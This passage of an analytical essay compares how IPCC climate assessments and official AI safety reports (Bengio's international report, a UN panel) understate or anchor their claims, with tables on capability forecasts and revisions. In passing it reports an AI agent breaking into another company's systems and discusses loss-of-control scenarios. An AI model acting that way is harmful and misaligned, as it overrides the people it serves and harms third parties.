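Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for the hypothesis "weak tea". In his view, the 2007 ice decision shows that scientists prefer what they can calculate rather than that they fear drama. He also gave examples of researchers who had happily made dramatic forecasts, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and whose critics had attacked the lack of physics behind those forecasts. A colleague signing as "stefan" replied under the article that such people are exceptions, and that staying in the moderate mainstream is much safer for a scientist.

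Some of the hypothesis's own supporters have also offered a rival explanation. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) attributed the IPCC's failure to project the future of West Antarctica partly to new science and partly to how the IPCC chose authors and how they worked together. Different authors might have produced a numerical projection under the same norms.

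Later comparisons of sea-level projections with measurements are mixed. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and it rose 9. The IPCC underestimated melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that newer regional projections agreed with the measurements, within their 90% intervals, across 96% of the ocean's area. Some were too high and others too low. Neither result looks like a general habit of understatement, though the error on ice is the kind Brysse and Hansen described.

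The University of Adelaide's *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change* reports that terms for the highest certainty appeared in barely 8% of the IPCC findings examined. The researchers took this as a sign of excessive caution. That inference is weak, because the evidence for the other 92% may have been less certain.

The most direct challenge came from Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa's *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (2026). They used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC documents and newspapers, and found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of its own technical summaries, while staying within the accepted ranges. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts the shift at between 4% and 13% of the largest possible one, which is at most about a quarter of a point on the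 study's scale of −2 to +2.

The study by Galiani and colleagues does not refute the least-drama hypothesis, although Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, thinks it does so comprehensively. It compared one IPCC text with another, whereas Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what happened. A summary can favour the top of a range that is itself too low. The shift was largest in 2007, when the IPCC left faster-flowing ice out of its range. The new study does show that scientists and governments writing for politicians will choose the more striking of two available figures.

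The hypothesis therefore holds best where a danger is hard to calculate and the authors can leave it out without stating anything false.

### Counting strengths and weaknesses in the AI reports

A claim about AI capability (what a system can do) is separate from a claim about risk (what harm may follow). A statement that AI can do a week's skilled work will sound alarmist to some colleagues and like advertising to others, so an author has two reasons to soften it, whereas the only one of these that applies to a warning about risk is the fear of sounding alarmist. Climate change differs in that the higher estimate is nearly always the more alarming one.

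If report writers were softening their claims about AI capability, they might attach a weakness to every strength. One way to check is to take the part of each summary that deals with capabilities, count the paragraphs or bullet points that describe something AI can already do or has become better at, and see how many are paired. A passage is paired if it also mentions something AI does badly, or a reason to doubt that test results carry over to real use. The count excludes headings, forecasts and adoption figures. The October 2025 update has no executive summary, so its row covers the highlights on capability and the key points of the capabilities chapter.

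| Text | Passages on capability | Paired with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, first full safety report | 4 | 1 |
| October 2025, Key Update | 8 | 6 |
| February 2026, second full safety report | 3 | 1 |
| July 2026, UN panel | 3 | 1 |

Half of the 18 passages are paired, and most of the pairs come from one document. The sample is small, and another reader might classify a few passages differently. For example, in the UK government's January 2025 report, Bengio's team followed a list of AI's skills with the remark that capabilities are hard to estimate. That passage counts as unpaired here because the remark allows that AI might be either better or worse than it looks.

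The unpaired passages mostly say in general terms that AI has improved. When authors listed specific skills, they were more likely to mention weaknesses too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI excels at generating code and answering expert-level questions but struggles to count objects in an image. The October update has by far the most pairs, yet it had fewer outside reviewers than the full editions before and after it. Its caution therefore probably came from the writers, or from the many benchmarks it discusses, each of which has known faults.

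A limitation is a sign of bias only if it was untrue or the authors gave it too much weight. The table shows what has since happened to five limitations.

| Limitation | When written | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable at extended tasks on computers (January 2025) | true, with a best 50% time horizon of 18 minutes | largely out of date, at about a working week |
| High scores come from narrow maths tests, not open-ended problems (October 2025) | true | out of date, since AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis |
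| Low success on realistic workplace tasks (October 2025) | true | partly true, since no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
| Trouble recovering from basic errors in long workflows (February 2026) | true | probably much reduced, since a week-long task leaves room for many errors |
| Trouble with complex or multi-step projects (July 2026) | true if the work must be reliable, doubtful at 50% success | less true |

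None of the five was plainly false, so the authors do not seem to have invented weaknesses to appear sober. But reported weaknesses go out of date sooner than reported strengths, so a sentence that was balanced when published will understate AI capability a year later, even if its authors felt no reluctance. The October update paired gold-medal performance in mathematics with a warning about narrow tests, which gave a fair picture for perhaps a few months.

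The UN panel promised a "balanced" analysis, which it defined in the first lines of its summary as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a better definition than giving good and bad news equal space, but it doesn't fit findings about capability well. A system that is very good at biology is hopeful for medicine and worrying for security, so a finding about its skill is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. A panel could meet this standard on benefits and dangers while describing systems that are a generation old.

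The forecasts in these reports were mostly too low, as the least-drama hypothesis predicts. But Cotra's personal forecasts for 2026 were also too low, and she did not need a committee's approval. Brysse and colleagues themselves noted that predictions may simply lag behind a system that changes nonlinearly. To separate reluctance from honest error, someone would have to ask the contributors anonymously what they believed before publication and compare their answers with the text. Shanklin's remark suggests this would be worth doing.

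### The charge that official reports exaggerate

Many critics think that the AI reports are too alarmist, and they can cite passages that support this view. The United Nations panel warned in July 2026 that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the UK government's January 2025 report, Bengio's team wrote that some experts expected harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the series, had already shown that they were willing to sound alarming when they signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

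Some of the criticism comes from contributors to the reports. Ireland's nominee called the tone of the interim report excessively negative. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who served as an adviser and a writer on both full editions, argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that drastic policies against speculative dangers could themselves do harm. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues accused the UN panel of presenting a company's poor security as mysterious machine behaviour.

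Critics can also point to claims that came from companies, such as the o3 mathematics score that Bengio's January 2025 note took from OpenAI.

Committee members who remember the field's past forecasts also have good reason to ask for more evidence than a company's announcement. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

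Most of these complaints concern risks, and they may apply to different chapters from the complaint that the reports are outdated. A report can overstate the risk of a distant catastrophe and still give a time horizon that is months old. The January 2025 edition, for instance, discussed the loss of human control over AI but forecast a range of progress so wide that it could hardly be wrong.

The summaries also hedge their warnings at least as carefully as their capability claims. In January 2025, Bengio's team reported that some experts saw loss of control as implausible, some as likely, and others as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. They added that experts broadly agreed that current systems could not cause it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues qualified a weakness, where the summaries usually qualify a strength, writing that current systems lacked the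 necessary capabilities "but they are improving in relevant areas". An official reading that sentence a year later would at least know to assume that systems had become more capable since.

### Whether the norm weakened in 2026

The wording did become bolder. In January 2025, Bengio's team defined loss of control in terms of "hypothetical future scenarios". The definition in the summary of the next edition of their report omitted "hypothetical", and in September 2026 the UN panel said that the main risk factors had occurred together in a real system.

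Judging by their forewords, ministers' language changed less. In January 2025 the French and British ministers called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that nobody would adopt it without safety. A year later Britain's minister wrote mostly about growth and partnerships, while India's mentioned "dangerous capability thresholds" and high-impact failures. Official language still matters, because a committee risks little by discussing loss of control once heads of government do so openly. If politicians become more alarmed than the evidence warrants, the same committee may find it harder to publish a reassuring result.

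The bolder wording may reflect events rather than a loss of inhibition. Between the February report and the September brief, an AI agent broke into another company's systems, and a writer with unchanged standards would also have written something stronger after that. The change is also clearer for risk than for capability. The UN panel wrote of catastrophe in its summary, but in the same summary it wrote only that agents would "soon" do tasks that take days.

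### Remedies

Authors could state probabilities. A warning of a 30% risk is still honest if nothing happens, and a minister who acts on risks above 20% can use it. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues took a step in this direction by including forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* suggests a simpler approach for the IPCC, routinely using the phrase "more likely than not", as courts do. An AI committee could use the phrase for systems it has not been able to test. Stating probabilities sacrifices little rigour as long as authors explain where the numbers came from, since a figure based on a show of hands can look like a measurement.

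A separate chapter on unlikely but serious possibilities would let a report include them without strong evidence. IPCC authors rate their confidence in each finding on a five-level scale, and according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), statements with "very low confidence" are largely missing from the final reports. This filter excludes possibilities with thin evidence, however bad the consequences would be. The IPCC avoided this for sea level in 2021 by keeping a narrower likely range but adding that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

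Such a chapter could easily fill with fantasies. Schmidt points out that scientists can examine and dismiss some catastrophes, such as a sudden methane release large enough to change the global climate. An AI chapter should likewise include what the evidence has ruled out. Reviewers would have to spend more time on it than on other chapters of its length, because journalists would turn to it first. The chapter could start from the February 2026 report's four scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration.

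The third remedy is for an outside body to check each edition's statements a year later and publish its false alarms and omissions. At present a false alarm brings ridicule, but hardly anyone counts the dangers and capabilities that a report failed to mention. Pielke supports outside scoring of the IPCC with an example from baseball. A study of 3.5 million pitches found that umpires slightly favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. The bias vanished where a camera system checked their calls, even though nobody had retrained or punished the umpires.

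The scorers have to count both false alarms and misses. If they counted only false alarms, a report with no warnings would score best, and if they counted only misses, authors would warn about everything. The scorers could weight the two errors using F and M from the threshold formula, so a ministry that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm would give it four times the weight. Scoring would take some staff time but would not make the report less rigorous. Results would come slowly because one edition a year produces few cases.

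### What a false alarm costs

On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, after finding high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine there. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and *The Wall Street Journal* called the affair another blow to its credibility. The scientists had said only that a hole "could" develop, but this careful wording did not protect them, and stating a probability might not have either.

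The chemistry was sound, and in 2011 the Arctic did have an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica. Eight days after the warning, President George H. W. Bush brought forward the American phase-out of the main ozone-destroying chemicals to the end of 1995, a decision few people would now call a mistake.

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of it. Sceptics still cite the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous, although later models have helped criminals in ways that GPT-2 could not.

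A worst case can also damage credibility when scientists withdraw it. According to Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, President Trump claimed in 2026 that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" after it moved away from its most extreme warming scenario. Media Matters, which campaigns against conservative media, says this misrepresents a technical update. Pielke argues that researchers had left themselves open to criticism by presenting that scenario as business as usual. On either view, the scenario would have been less damaging to drop if it had been clearly labeled a worst case from the start.

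These cases show that the damage is real, but not how long it lasts or how many later warnings people ignored because of it. In NASA's case the more worrying effect was on the agency itself, whose spokesman said it would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A committee that applied that rule to AI would have to wait until the system it was describing had been replaced.

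## Anchoring on earlier official texts

A committee writing the second edition of a report usually starts from a text that reviewers have read and officials have cleared. Anyone who changes a sentence has to defend the change to colleagues, reviewers and perhaps a ministry that liked the old version, but keeping the sentence rarely requires an explanation. Wording can therefore stay in the report after the evidence no longer supports it, even if nobody on the committee is timid or badly informed.

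Numbers influence people in a similar way. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of UN member states were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

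An earlier edition is a much better starting point than a number from a wheel spun in an anchoring experiment, because the edition was based on evidence. New evidence is often noisy, as METR's wide confidence intervals show, and a committee that replaced its old figure after every new test would reproduce each test's errors. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the starting point, and how much harm this does depends on whether the quantity being estimated is changing.

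### How a gap becomes permanent

Suppose that each edition closes a share s of the gap between the previous figure and the truth, and that the true level rises by g doublings between editions. If the gap is x doublings just after one edition, it will have grown to x + g by the next. The authors close a share s of that, which leaves (1 − s)(x + g). The gap stops changing when this equals x, because each edition then removes exactly as much as progress has added. Solving for x gives a lasting gap of

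g(1 − s)/s

For a yearly report and a doubling time of 131 days, g is about 2.8.

| Share of the gap closed | Lasting gap | Understatement at publication | Understatement a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 doublings | factor of 7 | factor of 49 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 doublings | factor of 1.6 | factor of 11 |
| 1 | none | none | factor of 7 |

The gap builds up over several editions. If the first edition was exactly right and s is 0.5, the second edition's figure is too low by a factor of 2.6, the third's by 4.3 and the fourth's by 5.5. From then on the published figure rises almost as fast as the frontier. Readers who compare editions will see large upward revisions every year and have little reason to suspect that the report is always behind.

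Publishing twice a year would halve g. If s stayed at 0.5, the lasting understatement would fall from a factor of 7 to 2.6. But if writers felt entitled to move only half as far in each short update, s would fall to 0.25 and the factor would rise to 18.

The AI reports show little sign of this problem in their measured figures. The time horizon in the October 2025 Key Update nearly matched the longest public result, so s was close to 1. Authors can look up a new test score quickly, but replacing growth rates, scenarios and definitions takes more work.

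### Climate sensitivity

The best-documented case of a figure that stayed the same is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Gavin Schmidt (2006) explained in *Climate sensitivity* that Charney had results from two climate models, 2°C and 4°C, and widened the range by half a degree at each end.

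The IPCC largely kept this range until 2013. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned it to 1.5°C in its next assessment (Hausfather, 2018, *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*). It did not narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C until 2021.

In a 1998 study, *Anchoring devices in science for policy*, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues found that scientists had kept the same range for two decades, partly by changing what the numbers meant, even though the evidence had changed a great deal. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes how modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, and later to tell policymakers how much warming to expect. In 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, made the range one of his key messages to the first conference of governments under the UN climate convention. After that, the IPCC would probably have had to explain a new range to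 diplomats as well as scientists.

Climate scientists have a good reply. Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that Charney's panel knew so little that it greatly underestimated the uncertainty. On this view, scientists learned a lot over the following decades, but they also found that the original estimate had been more uncertain than the panel thought, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The 2013 change also looks more like a response to evidence than a habit. Estimates from the temperature record were lower than those from other methods, so the IPCC extended its range downwards. Pearce (2013) noted that the IPCC also stopped giving a best estimate, which had been about 3°C, because the lines of evidence disagreed. The IPCC later concluded that the low estimates had been biased, partly because they did not account for how the pattern of ocean warming changes over time.

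The range may still have influenced some of the evidence for it. The IPCC acknowledged in 2021 that research teams sometimes retune or discard a model that performs badly before they publish it, and may change its climate sensitivity in the process, "whether intentionally or not". If a team treated a value outside the accepted range as a sign of a fault, its published model would not be fully independent evidence for the range. This effect cannot have been very strong, since about 35% of the newest models had values above 4.5°C, according to Hausfather. Rounding may also have hidden small shifts in the evidence, because the IPCC gives climate sensitivity to the nearest half degree.

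The old figure held up well as an estimate. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, the midpoint of Charney's range. Climate sensitivity changes so little on the timescale of these reports that g is practically zero, and there is no lasting gap as long as each edition adjusts at least a little. The main harm from anchoring would have been a range that stayed too wide for too long. Hausfather cites an economic study in which halving the uncertainty could be worth trillions of dollars, although Dessler doubts that refining the range makes much difference to policy. With AI capability, g is 2.8 a year, so the same reluctance to adjust would leave the figure permanently too low.

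### A test for slow revision

Outsiders can look for anchoring before the outcome is known by examining how forecasters revise their forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that forecasters who use all available information cannot predict the direction of their own next revision, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast next year should raise it now. Successive revisions of a forecast for the same event should therefore be uncorrelated, and a long run in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly.

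Suppose news justifies raising a forecast by eight hours, and the forecaster closes half of the remaining gap at each revision. The forecast rises by four hours, then two, then one, without any further news. In general, if the forecaster closes a share s of the gap each time, each revision equals 1 − s times the previous one, plus a response to anything new. The correlation between successive revisions therefore gives a rough estimate of 1 − s, and so of s.

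Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. Earlier, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters took in news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. Such forecasters may know that a figure is too low and still raise it in stages, because a sudden jump makes the previous forecast look foolish.

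The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly wealthy countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted its solar projections against what happened. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reports that the projections rose steadily with each new edition. If revisions were equally likely to go up or down, ten in a row would go up about once in a thousand times.

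Koomey noticed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA updated its starting point each year but hardly changed the trend that followed. Installations had been growing fast, yet the IEA's main scenario projected that they would level off almost at once. The 2018 edition projected a decline to about 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, pv magazine reports in *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

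The IEA can answer that these projections are scenarios. They describe what would happen if governments kept roughly to existing policies, so they have to rise whenever governments adopt stronger ones. Nordhaus designed his test for forecasts, so a scenario can fail it without being badly made. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2025) recommends treating the IEA's scenarios as a conservative benchmark rather than a prediction.

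Policy is only part of the explanation. Koomey pointed out that solar panels had become 20 to 25% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, so even flat sales would have lowered their price and attracted more buyers. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University reported in pv magazine that the IEA, in its *Outlooks* from 1993 to 2022, had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but had largely underestimated solar power. Even its 2022 scenario for reaching net zero emissions had solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040, not far above the 593 GW that the world added in 2024.

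The IEA also makes actual forecasts of renewable power, which are a fairer test. It raised its forecast by about 38% in 2021 and another 28% in 2022, based on the totals in Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years*. The IEA attributed the second increase to the energy crisis and new policies, which it could hardly have foreseen in full. It has also revised downwards on bad news, lowering the forecast by 5% in 2025, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. But in the *Outlook*, the 2025 scenario for existing policies still has annual solar additions stalling at around the 2024 level, according to pv magazine.

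Bengio's team made a similar choice in February 2026, when they updated the length of tasks AI can complete but kept the older seven-month doubling time for their projection. One case does not establish a pattern. Nobody can yet apply Nordhaus's test to the AI reports, because the reports have not included successive numerical forecasts of the same event. If every edition included a median forecast of the length of tasks AI will be able to complete at the end of 2030, outsiders could begin to test the revisions after four or five editions.

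### Inherited wording in the AI reports

The definition of an AI system has passed through several official texts. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four versions, two of them from the OECD.

| Text | Objectives | Autonomy | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | systems are "designed to operate" with it | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
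| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | systems vary in it | adds content |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "designed to operate" returns | same as 2023 |
| UN panel, July 2026 | not mentioned | systems have "varying degrees" of it | adds actions |

In 2023 the OECD introduced the central idea that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the later EU and UN texts repeat it almost word for word. Salvaggio objects that the changes to the wording have gradually removed the people who design AI and choose its goals, and he expects the UN's version to shape policy for years. EU lawmakers partly reversed this trend by putting "designed" back. The UN panel made its own changes, dropping objectives and adding that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". But Salvaggio also quotes a later passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment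 decisions.

The inherited definition probably contributes little to the capability lag, because it is broad enough to cover both a chatbot from 2023 and an agent that can complete a week's work. That breadth also means an official can't learn from the definition that anything has changed.

The outlook passages in the two full safety reports have a similar structure. The first report, published by the UK government, gives a range from slow to extremely rapid progress. In the second, Bengio and colleagues added a date and reasons, and drew on new OECD research. But their summary still describes slow, middle and fast paths without probabilities, although the longest measured time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to about five hours in the meantime.

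A slowdown was still possible, for instance if developers ran short of data or energy, so Bengio's team had good reason to keep it in the range. But readers cannot tell whether the team reconsidered how likely a slowdown was or carried the possibility over from the first edition.

Only 13 of the second edition's 33 writers had also written for the first, and the newcomers included both lead writers and all three chapter leads. But of the 24 senior advisers on the 2026 list, who reviewed the drafts, 23 had advised on the first edition. New writers may be less attached to the first edition's wording, but they still had to satisfy reviewers who had seen it before.

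At least five of the 40 members of the panel that produced the UN report had also contributed to the safety reports. Besides Bengio, Ludermir and Schölkopf, they include Hoda Heidari, who wrote for the first edition, and Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee on that edition's advisory panel.

Both bodies also use the phrase "evidence dilemma", but as with climate sensitivity, the meaning changed while the wording stayed the same. Bengio and colleagues include the danger of acting too early, while the July summary from the United Nations panel mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late.

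Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written them from different sources. An official who finds the phrase in both might not realize this and think that two groups had independently reached the same conclusion. The other 35 members of the UN panel did accept the text, which adds some support.

### What continuity is good for

Stable terms let readers compare editions. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least about two in three, so readers in 2021 could see that its likely range for climate sensitivity was half as wide as in 2013. If the IPCC had also redefined "likely", readers could not have told how much of the change came from better evidence. AI reports from 2026 use three definitions of loss of control, which makes such comparisons difficult. The United Nations panel presents continuity as one of its advantages over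 other expert groups, and hopes its findings will be comparable across regions and "resilient to political cycles".

Stable definitions matter even more in law. A company has to know whether its product counts as an AI system before it can comply with the EU's rules, and regulators in different countries can cooperate more easily if their laws use the same words.

Climate policy shows both the benefit and the risk of relying on an earlier official text. In its first report, the IPCC offered a way to convert other greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. The result depends heavily on the period of comparison, so the scientists gave values for three periods as candidates for discussion. According to Lahn, governments soon treated the conversion as an established fact and used it for emission targets and carbon trading. A common measure made both workable, but correcting a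 figure can be expensive once trading prices depend on it.

A committee could therefore keep the same definitions, probability terms and units of measurement across editions, but estimate the level and growth of AI capability from scratch each time.

### Fresh baselines and change logs

The IPCC's 2021 revision of its climate sensitivity estimate started from a fresh baseline. A 2020 study by Steven Sherwood and colleagues had laid the groundwork. According to a Carbon Brief guest post, the study first established what each line of evidence implied about climate sensitivity and then combined them. Its likely range was 2.6 to 4.1°C, and leaving out any one line of evidence widened that only to 2.3 to 4.5°C. The IPCC also combined separate lines of evidence, and for the first time did not directly use climate models' own values for climate sensitivity.

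That study took a large team several years, but an AI committee could do something much smaller. Two or three people who had not worked on the previous edition could write the main capability paragraphs from current evidence before reading the old ones, and the committee could then discuss the differences. This might take them a week or two. Reviewers would also have more work, because they could no longer skim sentences they had already approved.

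A cheaper method is to bring the old figure up to date before adjusting it. If the authors first raise it by an expected growth of e doublings, the lasting gap falls to

(g − e)(1 − s)/s

Even the outdated seven-month doubling time gives an e of 1.7 a year. With s at 0.5, that would reduce the lasting understatement from a factor of about 7 to about 2. Authors who expect too much growth will end up with a figure that is too high, so they should still check it against the latest measurements.

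A published change log would make it harder for drafters to keep old sentences out of habit. Bengio and colleagues came close to one in February 2026 with a page of key developments since the first edition of their report. The page describes how AI and its use had changed, but does not list which earlier findings they had revised or withdrawn. The IPCC was more specific in 2021 about one change, the rise in its estimates of climate sensitivity from the temperature record. It attributed the rise to higher measured warming, a stronger effect from doubling carbon dioxide, a larger cooling effect from airborne particles, and an allowance for the changing pattern of warming.

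An AI committee could list every main finding from its previous edition and mark it as kept, changed or withdrawn, with a one-line reason. The committee would then have to justify keeping a finding as well as changing one. Making the list would take a few days and would not weaken any other check, although hostile readers could quote the withdrawals as proof that the committee had always been wrong, as President Trump did with the IPCC's extreme warming scenario. For some findings, the reason would only be that nobody had found newer evidence, but an official would at least know that the committee had looked and how old the existing evidence was.

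## Writing claims that stay useful as AI improves

Officials would rely on a report for about a year even if its committee had the newest evidence, full access to unreleased models and no attachment to the previous edition. AI's time horizon might grow sevenfold in that year. The committee can't prevent this, but it can help readers allow for it by dating each claim, stating how fast the figures are growing, and publishing forecasts and scenarios. Dates and growth rates are easy to add, but forecasts take more work, and recent ones have mostly been too low.

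### Naming the model, the test and the date

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that in software development "the most capable systems achieve only 50% success" on tasks of just over two hours, and that 80% success requires much simpler tasks of 25 minutes. The sentence names no system and no date. The figures are METR's results for GPT-5, so a dated version could read:

> In METR's tests, GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, and about 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. The longest 50% time horizon that METR had published by 30 November 2025 was 2 hours 53 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

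This version is nearly twice as long as the original, but it will still be true in 2030. Writing it would also have meant looking up the best model, which would have shown that GPT-5 had already lost its lead before the evidence cut-off. A summary could keep the short sentence and put the names and dates in a table next to it.

Claims that AI cannot do something need more than a date. A table in the same chapter lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including maths and science problems that require novel insight. Bengio and colleagues had warned that results depend so much on examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove a system lacks an ability. A safer sentence would name the models that failed, the problems they tried and their computing budget. Readers could then see that nobody had tested the newer models, and would be less likely to assume a permanent limit.

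Missing dates can also make projections less useful. Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and later in the chapter that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if it keeps rising fivefold each year. Neither sentence gives a starting year. The two figures may start from different years, since fivefold annual growth produces a 125-fold increase in three years and a 3,125-fold increase in five.

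### Stating the trend

A date shows how old a claim is, but not how much has changed since. To work that out, a reader also needs the growth rate, with a range for both the rate and the starting level. If H is the time horizon on the date of the evidence and d is the doubling time, then after t days the projection runs from

lowest H × 2^(t/longest d) to highest H × 2^(t/shortest d)

In November 2025, Bengio's team could have written that the best measured horizon was 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411, and that horizons had been doubling every 133 to 213 days. The faster rate comes from their October update and the slower one from the seven-month trend in the February edition. A reader applying those rates a year later would have estimated 9 to 19 hours from the central figure and 4 to 46 hours from the whole interval. By then the best models had reached about 40 hours. The full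 range is very wide, but it includes that result, while a reader who had only "just over two hours" would have underestimated it by a factor of 15 to 20.

Few ministers will work with exponents, so the report could print the multipliers instead. For these doubling times, the multipliers are about 2 to 3 after six months and 3 to 7 after a year.

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so they need a different calculation. One can apply the growth to the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the score. If the odds double at regular intervals, a score of 10% rises to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and then 88%. Progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although the odds grow at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames some of his own low forecasts on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10%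 to 20%.

### The forecasts in the 2026 report

Some important questions have no trend to extend, such as whether AI will speed up research on AI. For these, authors can ask forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other experts, "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and members of the public. Bengio and colleagues used the panel's results in the 2026 edition, along with a pilot study by METR and an extrapolation of METR's time horizons.

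| Forecast in the February 2026 report | Basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% on the FrontierMath test by 2027 | expert panel, 50% chance | passed by June 2026 |
| 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | expert panel, 50% chance | passed by June 2026 |
| Tasks of several hours, at 80% success, by 2027 | seven-month doubling time | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Tasks of several days, at 80% success, by 2030 | seven-month doubling time | open |
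| Six years of AI progress (as in 2018–2024) within two years | METR pilot: 20% from AI forecasting experts, 8% from superforecasters | open |
| Autonomous vehicles still in limited use in 2030 | expert panel | open |

Both FrontierMath forecasts were out of date within about four months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the part of the test that the panel's forecasts covered.

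However, the test had changed in the meantime. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June version addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If a third of the official answers were wrong, a solver who got every problem right would have scored about 67% on the old version, below the 75% forecast for 2030. Some of the rise from 40% at the end of 2025 therefore probably came from correcting the test. But a model that scored 87% on the corrected problems had clearly gone well beyond what the experts expected.

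Bengio and colleagues also described these problems as "undergraduate-level", but Epoch AI describes them as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students. An official who read only the report could have concluded that AI would struggle with ordinary university mathematics until 2027.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The OECD's four scenarios, none of which has an assigned probability, are for readers who need to plan for several outcomes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) introduced them on the same day that the safety report came out, and the safety report presents all four as plausible.

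| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its own errors, but is poor at learning new skills | antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
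| Progress continues | an expert collaborator that does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and learns on the job | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

Nobody can say which scenario is right until 2030, but there is already evidence against the first as written. It describes gains hitting fundamental limits after 2025, yet the longest measured time horizon rose from about five hours to about 40 during 2026. Progress could still stall, though at a higher level than the OECD described.

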